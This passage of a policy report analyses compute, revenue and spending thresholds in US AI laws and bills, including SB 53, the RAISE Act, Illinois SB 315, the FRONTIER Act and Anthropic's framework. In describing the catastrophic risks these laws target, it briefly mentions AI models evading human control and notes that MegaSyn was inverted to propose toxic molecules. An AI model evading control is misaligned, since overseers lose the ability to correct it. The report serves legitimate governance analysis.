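The most capable public model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated that its training had taken about a fifth of the threshold, or 2 × 10^25 operations, and that the compute used to train AI models had been doubling every six months. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes a little over a year:

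log₂(5) × 6 months ≈ 14 months

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the trend suggested that the first model above the threshold would appear around mid-2024. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites other proposals that, like the order, set thresholds above every system already in use, at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP.

The 10^26 FLOP threshold reflects how far beyond GPT-4 the government expected the next models to be, not any known level of danger. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* calls it arbitrary, and the computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in the Associated Press story, saw "no clear scientific support" for using such figures as a proxy for risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety laws, accepted that the thresholds might not capture exactly the right models but thought this was a poor reason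 to do nothing. Hooker's criticism would be stronger if the order had banned models above the threshold or required costly safeguards for them.

### A threshold that no known model had reached

No model was publicly known to exceed 10^26 FLOP while the order was in force. Heim and Koessler found none that a developer had officially reported by July 2024. In September, BIS cited Epoch AI's public data and wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, in a version dated after the order was revoked, also found no known model above it. Companies often keep their compute secret, so one may have crossed the threshold without outsiders knowing.

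A threshold can be useful even if it covers no models at first. Heim and Koessler consider models beyond the current frontier the most important ones to include, because their abilities may be unprecedented and hard to predict. Setting the threshold above the current frontier gives officials early notice and lets them establish a reporting system before the first such model arrives. It also places almost no burden on the developers of existing models. California state senator Scott Wiener made a similar argument for his bill, which used the same compute figure. He wanted to exclude models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm.

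Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator should choose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP only if it believes that no current model has worrying abilities, even after further refinement. They cite research in which refinements after pre-training improved models by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A fivefold gain would make a model trained with GPT-4's compute perform like one trained with about 10^26 FLOP. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made a related objection in 2024, telling the Associated Press that developers were already doing more with smaller models.

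The order had no procedure for covering an individual model below the threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below its own threshold, but Commerce would have had to change the technical conditions for everyone. BIS suggested that future updates might limit the number of additional companies required to report, which implies a higher threshold. If Commerce had kept raising the threshold above the compute used to train the newest models, no company would have had to report those models.

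### The lower threshold for biology

The order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. This is a thousandth of the general threshold, and it is the clearest example of a compute threshold specific to one field. At Clark's 2024 prices, 10^23 operations would cost about $104,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

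Specialised models can be dangerous with far less compute, which is the argument for a lower figure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a program for designing drugs. Researchers reversed its goal so that it searched for highly poisonous molecules, and within six hours it had proposed tens of thousands, including known agents and new compounds predicted to be at least as deadly. Tools of this kind fall far below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. But the biological threshold might not have covered MegaSyn either, because MegaSyn designs chemical molecules and the order referred only to biological sequences.

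Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense in biology. A threshold works only if more compute reliably brings more ability, and researchers had not established this well for specialised tools, such as those that predict protein shapes. Data quality matters much more for these tools than for general models. The tools also need about a hundredth as much compute as general models, so a threshold low enough to include them could cover many developers. Heim and Koessler thought a threshold was more promising for language models trained on biological data, although there was little research on those either.

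The word "primarily" in the order creates another difficulty. Outsiders would struggle to verify how much of a model's training data was biological, and developers can lower that share by adding other data. A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, fifty times the biological threshold, has to report it if 60 per cent of the data is biological. If the developer adds ordinary text until the share falls to 40 per cent, neither threshold covers the model, even though it has learned from the same biological sequences.

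The biological threshold of 10^23 operations also fitted poorly with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which required tens of billions of parameters. The European Commission associates 10^23 operations with models of about one billion parameters.

Few developers would have noticed these problems at first, because only one model had crossed the biological threshold by July 2024, according to an estimate that Heim and Koessler cite. BIS left biological models out of its quarterly reports and planned a separate survey for them.

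## California, New York and Illinois: training compute plus developer revenue

Three US states have enacted laws on advanced AI that keep the training compute threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order and add a threshold for the developer's revenue. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The three definitions are nearly identical, so a developer that meets one will generally meet them all. Most of the debate over which developers to cover took place in California, where the governor vetoed an earlier bill in 2024.

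### The bill that Newsom vetoed

That first bill was SB 1047, Scott Wiener's 2024 proposal. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and set a separate, lower threshold for companies that fine-tuned such a model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and assess its risks before release, subject to outside audits. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A new state board could have changed which models the bill covered.

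At 2024 prices, the two conditions were nearly equivalent, since Clark estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $104 million. If the price halved, 10^26 operations would cost about $52 million, and a developer would have to use about 1.9 × 10^26 to spend $100 million. A cost condition therefore raises the effective compute threshold as computing gets cheaper, without any change to the law.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He accepted the need for safety rules but, in a passage the committee quotes, rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

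His objection is fair, and adjusting a compute threshold can't fully answer it. A threshold low enough to include specialised tools such as MegaSyn would also include many harmless models.

California's second attempt kept the 10^26 threshold and did not try to answer the objection. It limited the main duties to companies with high revenue, which left out even more models. In the new law's opening findings (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

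### How SB 53 acquired a revenue test

SB 53, also by Wiener, began without a revenue test. In the version that reached the Assembly committee in July 2025, a "large developer" was anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The committee added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue, saying it wanted "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". It also added a requirement for yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

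The committee's second analysis lists changes that had narrowed the bill by September to meet the concerns of opponents, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. The changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed the audits, and gave developers above 10^26 but below the revenue threshold a few lighter duties.

These changes reduced the duties of some companies and added duties for others. A company with $300 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had all the duties under the July amendments, but has only the light ones under the final law. A company with the same model and $50 million in revenue would have had no duties under the July amendments, but now has the light ones.

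The July version of the bill applied a large developer's duties to its foundation models in general, including those below the threshold of 10^26 operations, although the developer could leave some out if it explained why they posed no material catastrophic risk. The final law excludes every model below that threshold. If a company trains a flagship with 3 × 10^26 operations and then a smaller model with 2 × 10^25, only the flagship is covered. European Union law would presume that both are systemic-risk models.

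Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Anthropic had supported it.

### Which models and developers SB 53 covers

SB 53 sets its coverage through a series of definitions, starting with "foundation model", which means a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A weather model does not qualify, however much compute it uses. A model that works only with protein sequences probably does not qualify either, and SB 53 has no equivalent of the lower threshold for biological models in Biden's order.

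A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Counting both kinds prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification, so a developer must add up separate runs on the same model. The federal proposal of 2024 had left that point open.

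The definition is much shorter than the European Commission's guidelines. It does not mention the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the EU counts if the data are private, or the compute behind a stronger model from which a new one learns by distillation. Developers must decide for themselves whether such compute is part of a "training run", and their answers could differ widely.

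A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The definition includes compute that the person "intends to use", so a company qualifies as soon as it begins a large enough run. The definition refers to compute used by the person, which suggests that a company modifying someone else's model need not count the compute used to train the original.

Suppose a company takes Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and adds 9 × 10^25 of its own:

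3.8 × 10^25 + 9 × 10^25 = 1.28 × 10^26

The result looks like a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26 operations on it. On this reading, nobody is its frontier developer and nobody has to report on it. Under the EU's one-third rule, the second company would have used about seven times the cutoff. The case is unusual today because few companies use that much compute on another company's model.

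The last definition, "large frontier developer," covers any frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. An investor with a minority stake and no control is not an affiliate. A laboratory with $20 million in sales is therefore large if its parent company has $10 billion in sales from any business. If affiliates' revenue didn't count, a big company could have escaped most of the law by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

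Unlike the EU, California does not let a developer exempt a model by proving that it is weak, and the state cannot designate an unusually capable model that falls below the compute threshold, such as one trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. Meta's revenue is far above $500 million, but SB 53 does not cover Llama 3.1 405B because its training used too little compute. The law only encourages developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold.

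### What each tier must do

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller company's report must give its website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It need not cover dangerous abilities or tests.

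Frontier developers of every size must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or punish safety staff who report dangers.

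Only large frontier developers have to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how the company identifies and manages catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Because of the oversight condition, a company could treat a model that helps a human hacker as outside the definition. The July version had included assisting in a cyberattack.

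Large developers' transparency reports must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. About every three months, these developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally.

### Whether SB 53 requires tests

SB 53 does not require developers to run any specific test. The committee wrote that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck's chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the final text dropped direct references to testing and refers to "assessments" instead. An assessment could be a month of work by expert testers or a written argument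 that a new model resembles an old one.

Even so, the law makes it difficult for a large developer to do nothing. The developer's framework must describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law also requires the developer to follow its framework, so a promise there to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons becomes a legal duty. The summary of results is due by the day of release, so the developer generally has to finish any promised tests by then.

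The weakness is that developers write their own commitments. A developer that commits to demanding tests takes on more legal risk than one that commits to vague reviews, and SB 53 sets no minimum. Publicity limits this problem in practice, since anyone can compare the frameworks. The law also removes one possible obstacle to outside testing. Giving a model to another organisation mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer can do this before its transparency report is ready.

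Under the law, compute and revenue first decide which companies must have a framework. The capability thresholds that each company sets in its framework then decide which models get the most thorough examination. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't need a framework, so it doesn't have to set these thresholds.

### New York's RAISE Act, as passed and as amended

New York's legislature took another route at first. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025, measured the developer's spending on compute, not its revenue. The original text, as Gluck sets it out, had two ways for a model to count as a frontier model:

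- its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute; or
- its developer made it by distillation from a frontier model, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

A company was a "large developer" if it had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models. There was no tier with lighter duties for developers below this threshold. Accredited universities were exempt to the extent that they did academic research.

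The distillation clause was the most original part of the bill because it covered models that a compute threshold misses. At Clark's 2024 prices, including his allowance for failed runs, $5 million buys about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, less than half the European threshold. The smaller model in the earlier example, with 2 × 10^25 operations, would have cost about $21 million. If its developer had distilled it from the flagship, New York's bill would have covered it, but California's law would not.

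The clause mainly stopped large developers from releasing small, capable models without scrutiny, and did not cover small rivals that distilled large developers' models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's frontier model would have made a frontier model under the second definition, but the start-up would not have been a large developer, because its total spending was far below $100 million. It would have had no duties until it had made about 17 such models.

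The original Act also required more of covered developers than SB 53 did. Before release, a large developer had to have a written safety protocol that described its testing procedure in detail, and to record its tests and their results. It could not release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Gluck concluded that New York, like California, did not explicitly mandate specific tests. Gluck is right about the wording, but a company could hardly show that it had obeyed the ban without testing the model.

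Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She complained that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

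The amendments replaced much of the text with California's, which has no ban on release. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California's definition of covered models. The amendments also removed the $100 million cost test and the separate route for distilled models. IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher, gives the new definition as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which should include almost any model on sale to the public.

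New York's amended law, like California's, covers both "frontier developers" and "large frontier developers", so companies below the revenue figure are not entirely exempt. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises companies to check which of the two they are, though Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes coverage as limited to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

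New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and Pozza and colleagues note that it can make rules. But New York dropped the two features that had set its coverage rules apart, a spending test and a clause on distillation. Companies now have one definition to follow in both states, though nobody will learn how New York's approach would have worked.

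### Illinois and the first required audits

Illinois copied the same definitions. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act sets its thresholds at 10^26 operations, including later modifications, and $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, including affiliates. The duties are close to California's, although summaries of risk assessments must be machine-readable and incidents must be reported within 72 hours.

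Illinois added a requirement that large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and transparency duties. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the earlier laws, which rely on what developers write about themselves.

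Illinois will require audits from 2028, whereas California considered requiring them from 2030 but dropped the idea. There may be few qualified auditors by 2028. The Illinois law requires only that auditors be competent in auditing and have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models.

A compliance audit checks whether a company kept the promises in its own framework. If a company promises to measure how well each model can find software flaws, the auditor checks that the company did so and followed its own procedure, but does not have to repeat the measurement. Audits make it harder for a company to break its promises, but a company that promises little can still pass after little testing.

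From 1 January 2027, the Illinois law requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the assessments it made under its framework, but does not require the developer to have a framework until 2028. This gap should matter little, because a company large enough for the Illinois law will already need a framework under California's.

In the engrossed version of the Illinois bill, which predates the text Pritzker signed, fines depend on the revenue test. Only large frontier developers face them, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A smaller company that failed to report a serious incident would have broken the law without facing a fine under that section. The same version requires large frontier developers to file a yearly disclosure statement and the state to publish a list of those that have filed. The public could see from the list which companies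 accept that they are covered, but not which of their models are.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier model | Foundation model above 10^26 operations, including later modifications | Same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same as California |
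| Large frontier developer | Above $500 million gross revenue with affiliates, preceding calendar year | Above $500 million revenue | Same as California |
| Lighter tier below the revenue figure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specific tests prescribed | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, for large frontier developers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

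California, New York and Illinois have converged, although the bills and laws taken together still differ. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis that runs to June 2026, found that US states and foreign governments disagree on key definitions and on scope. The three states' agreement could be temporary, since some proposals in Congress would override state laws on AI.

### What a revenue test does well

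The clearest reason for a revenue test is to protect small companies. Writing a framework, assessing every new model against it and publishing the results takes specialist staff, and the cost does not shrink in proportion to a company's revenue. A firm with $5 billion in revenue can hire a team for this work, but the same team could take up a large share of a $20 million firm's revenue. SB 53's findings state the aim of following the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

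The cost of reaching a compute threshold already keeps most small companies below it, but it will keep out fewer as prices fall. On the trend Heim and Koessler cited, a run that cost $104 million in 2024 would cost about $26 million in 2028. More start-ups could then cross 10^26 operations, and the revenue test would determine whether they had the full set of duties.

Revenue is also simple to establish. Companies calculate it every year for their accounts and taxes, and accountants have long experience checking it. A developer knows on 1 January whether it counts as a large developer for the coming year.

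The revenue threshold still leaves some room for dispute because SB 53 does not define "gross revenues". Suppose a developer sells $520 million of access through a cloud company that keeps 20 per cent. The developer is above the $500 million threshold if it records the full price as revenue, but below it if it records only the $416 million it receives. Most developers' revenue will be too far from the threshold for this to matter, and accounting standards already govern which figure to record.

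SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue conditions, which addresses the California working group's worry about enormous firms in other industries. A bank with $50 billion in revenue has no duties unless it also trains a model using more than 10^26 operations.

### What a revenue test misses

Revenue describes the developer, not the model. If two companies trained identical models with 3 × 10^26 operations, and one earned $400 million and the other $600 million, only the second would have to publish a framework and its assessments. Yet both models would pose the same danger to users and to victims of cyberattacks. Treating the companies differently makes sense only because of what each can afford, or if we assume that richer companies have more dangerous models.

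That assumption fails for a laboratory funded mainly by investors, because investment is not revenue. A company could raise $2 billion, sell products worth $40 million a year, and spend $300 million on training one of the most capable models in the world. In California it would be an ordinary frontier developer and would have to publish little more than the model's release date and the languages it supports. New York's original Act would have covered the company in full, because it counted spending on compute.

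The spending test missed a different kind of company. An industrial group with $50 billion in revenue might train a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations for $80 million. The original New York law would not have covered that group, but California's would cover it fully. Gluck observed that the two approaches could cover different groups of companies. Spending on training is closer to what the laws are about because it at least reflects the scale of the models. But revenue is easier to check, because a company need not separate the cost of one training run from the rest of its computing bill.

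The revenue test also uses the previous year's revenue. A company that earns $450 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 counts as small throughout 2027, even if it releases the most capable model on the market that November. It becomes large on 1 January 2028, and its yearly audits in Illinois begin 90 days later. AI companies can grow fast enough for this delay to cover the release of a whole generation of models. Similarly, a company whose revenue falls below $500 million stops counting as large the following year, even if people still use its models as much as before.

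A revenue test can also cover organisations that legislators might want to exempt. Large universities can take in well over $500 million a year from fees, grants and hospitals. New York's first version exempted their academic research, while SB 53 has no such exemption, as Gluck points out. No university is likely to train a model with 10^26 operations soon, but cheaper computing makes it more plausible.

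Under the lighter tier, a well-funded laboratory with few sales must still announce its frontier models and report serious incidents, so the state will at least know that it exists. But incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, and the revenue test exempts the laboratory from the assessment needed to examine models before release. Legislators could close most of this gap by covering any developer that exceeds either $500 million in revenue or a similar sum in spending or funds raised, which would still exempt start-ups with little money.

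### Revising the definitions

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the state's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The stated aim is for the terms to keep fitting models at the frontier and developers that are "well-resourced". The term "well-resourced" would allow the department to propose counting investment as well as revenue.

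The law tells the department what to weigh:

- thresholds in federal law and international standards;
- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies;
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that a definition covers it;
- how simple the definition is to apply;
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

Compute and revenue do well on the third and fourth of these because companies can estimate them early with simple arithmetic. A capability test would do badly on both, although it would come closest to addressing Newsom's 2024 objection. It may also be better than compute for outside verification, as the California working group had suggested.

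The department can only recommend changes, which need a new law, whereas the European Commission can amend its threshold by a delegated act. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation, though adding poorly resourced developers, or those well behind the frontier, would still have needed the legislature's approval. The legislature removed the attorney general's power in the September changes. Illinois will begin its own yearly reports, with any recommended changes to its Act, by January 2029.

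In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of companies as one of the first design decisions California faces in carrying out SB 53. They expect the early choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They see the law's purpose as producing evidence. It lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose what they find, and gives public bodies the means to check.

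If the purpose is to gather evidence, the revenue test has another drawback. The state will receive detailed risk assessments only from companies with high sales, which are the companies the public already knows most about. It will receive almost none from small laboratories with powerful models, so it will have little evidence for judging whether those laboratories have become dangerous enough to need the additional legislation anticipated in SB 53's findings.

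## Bills in the US Congress: training compute plus development spending

Members of Congress and Anthropic both drafted federal rules for advanced AI in 2026. Like the state laws, these proposals combine training compute with the developer's size, but they measure size partly by how much a company spends on AI. Measuring spending could cover laboratories funded by investors, which a revenue test largely misses. Whether it does depends on how each proposal combines the spending condition with its other conditions.

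### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The main bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It defines frontier models and frontier developers almost exactly as California does, with the same threshold of 10^26 training operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Tier | Condition besides a model above 10^26 operations | Main duties the tier adds |
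|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report regularly on risks from internal use |
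| Very large frontier developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed outside organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

Companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The revenue condition for the large tier averages less than $17 million a year, so it excludes only companies that sell very little, and a company's tier depends mostly on its spending. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a 2026 essay from the Canary Institute, estimates that the top tier covers roughly five companies.

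A company has to check both sums on the first day of every month, looking back over the previous 36 months. The monthly check makes the delay shorter than in the state laws, where a company that grows quickly can keep its old status until the next January. The 36-month window makes leaving a tier slow, because a large expense from almost three years ago still counts.

Both sums include affiliates, but the FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition excludes a parent company that owns a laboratory directly. This looks like a drafting error, but it matters because a rich parent's revenue and spending might not count towards its laboratory's tier.

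### Whether coverage brings testing

A developer in the lowest tier must publish a report with much the same basic facts about a model as California requires. The report must also cover any assessments of catastrophic risk the developer made under its safety framework. But developers in this tier don't need a framework, so they may have no assessments to report. As in California, crossing the compute threshold does not by itself require a developer to test a model.

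Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they assess whether each frontier model has dangerous abilities, and how they use the results to decide on release and internal use. California lets companies set their own standards for this. The FRONTIER Act gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue minimum requirements for the frameworks. The bill does not list specific tests, but the Under Secretary could use these requirements to require testing.

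In the top tier, the outside organisation must judge whether the safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder than checking whether the company kept its own promises, which is all the yearly audit covers. The organisation must report at least every six months, and within seven days if it learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The developer does not need the organisation's approval before releasing a model.

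The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including the model's use inside the company. This power covers all three tiers. But *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that only the licensed organisations must refer such risks to the secretary, and only top-tier developers must hire those organisations. For developers in the lower two tiers, Commerce would depend on incident reports and its own findings.

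### What counts as development spending

New York's original RAISE Act counted only the cost of compute for training frontier models. The much broader federal definition covers spending on the development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation of AI, whether or not the work leads to a frontier model. Researchers' salaries, failed experiments and small models should therefore count. The definition does not list running a finished model for customers.

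The bill also counts spending regardless of how a company records it in its accounts. If a company buys $4 billion of chips and uses them 30 per cent of the time for training and the rest to serve customers, the training share is $1.2 billion. If the company writes off the chips over five years, only $720 million of that share appears as an expense in the first three years, which is too little for the large tier. Under the bill, the whole $1.2 billion seems to count from the start.

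The FRONTIER Act has no method for calculating the 30 per cent. A company with the same chips could perhaps argue for 20 per cent ($800 million) and stay out of the large tier. Regulators would probably need records of how a company used its chips, which a revenue test does not require.

The federal bill counts spending on evaluation, so a company that had spent $990 million would enter the large tier if it spent another $10 million on tests. The effect is too small to matter for most developers, but there is little reason to have it. The European Commission leaves testing out of its compute count.

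### Thresholds that can only rise

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but may not lower any of them. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary must consider whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. The Act says the thresholds should cover the developers and models that present catastrophic risk, and no others. The Under Secretary must consider better algorithms, cheaper hardware and inflation, among other things.

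This power to raise thresholds but not lower them makes sense for the dollar amounts, because inflation gradually brings smaller companies over a fixed threshold and an increase can exclude them again. The compute threshold, however, may need to be lowered as algorithms improve.

Suppose a model with a dangerous ability takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train today, and a new training method later cuts this to 3 × 10^25. A model trained with the new method would fall below the threshold for a frontier model. Unless its developer had trained another model above the threshold, the company would fall outside all three tiers, whatever its revenue or spending. Commerce could not use its emergency power either, because that applies only to frontier models. Even if the Under Secretary agreed that the model was dangerous, covering it would require a new Act of Congress.

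The limit protects small developers from an official who wants to extend the law to them. But they would have the same protection if legislators let the official lower the compute threshold and kept the spending condition for the heavier duties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the Canary Institute was preparing to ask the sponsors to let the threshold go down instead of up. The European Commission can already raise or lower its own threshold.

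### Anthropic's either-or test

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations from June, proposes a lower compute threshold and a different condition on size. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also does one of two things:

- earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation; or
- spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

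Anthropic's proposal sets a compute threshold a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. Its spending threshold is three times as high, because the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion covers three years. Each proposal therefore covers some companies that the other does not. A company with $2 billion in AI revenue whose best model took 4 × 10^25 operations would be covered under Anthropic's proposal but have no duties under the FRONTIER Act. A company with a model at 2 × 10^26, revenue of $100 million a year and AI spending of $400 million a year would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but fall outside Anthropic's proposal, which has no lighter tier.

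Anthropic's test counts only revenue from AI, so a bank or carmaker would not qualify through its ordinary business. Like the FRONTIER Act's spending test, it requires a company to separate AI from the rest of its accounts. A search company that uses AI to choose advertisements could plausibly report very different amounts of AI revenue depending on how it did this.

The framework is more direct about testing than either the House bill or SB 53. Covered developers would have to test their models for four risks: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish summaries of the results and bring in at least one independent evaluator. Their six-monthly risk reports would cover all the models they offer to outsiders, even those trained with little compute.

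Anthropic sells the kind of models these thresholds are meant to cover, so it has a commercial interest in where the thresholds are set. It suggests that a government agency review the criteria every year. It also suggests that a capability threshold may become necessary if dangerous models take less compute to train, a problem the FRONTIER Act's one-way power can't solve.

### A laboratory with no revenue

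The difference between "and" and "or" is clearest for a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Suppose it has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and spent $2 billion on AI research and development in the past year.

| Rule | Compute condition | Size condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Met | Spending met, revenue not met | Only the lowest tier's duties |
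| California SB 53, large developer | Met | Revenue not met | Only the lighter duties |
| Anthropic's framework | Met | Spending met, which is enough | All duties |

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls this case the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was worth $32 billion by the essay's account but had published almost nothing about its work. The loophole was wider in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. According to *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, that draft's transparency duties applied roughly to laboratories with models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a laboratory with no sales would have been exempt.

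The new bill's lowest tier has no revenue condition, so at that level the bill is the fix welcomed in the later essay. But the two upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so the laboratory could spend $20 billion and still not need a safety framework or an auditor.

If the company began selling in March and earned $10 million a month, it would have earned $50 million by the end of July, which is not quite enough to make it a large developer, and $60 million by the end of August. It would become a large developer on 1 September. If the Act had been in force for more than a year, the company would have 90 days, until 30 November, to publish a framework. By then its first commercial model might have been on the market for nine months. In California, the same company would become a large developer only after earning more than $500 million in a calendar year.

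The revenue condition can exclude dangerous models, although one could defend it on the ground that a model without customers does less harm. A laboratory that lets anyone download its model for free can have many users and no revenue. A model can also be dangerous before release, if someone steals it or the developer loses control of it, which is why the FRONTIER Act also covers internal use. The simplest remedy would be to remove the $50 million condition. This would add only companies that have trained a frontier model and spent at least $1 billion, and they could easily afford an audit.

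### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic turned its framework into a draft bill and showed it privately to congressional offices. Politico published the text on 16 October 2026. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the bill would require covered developers to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and let registered evaluators review their models. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge.

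David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, asked on X whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and wrote that the draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

The 10^25 figure for the draft is probably right, although 24/7 Wall St. relies on Sacks's post for it. The June framework has the same figure, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the draft represents the framework's proposals. Baker Botts gives no compute threshold for the draft and mentions the revenue and spending conditions only as part of the framework.

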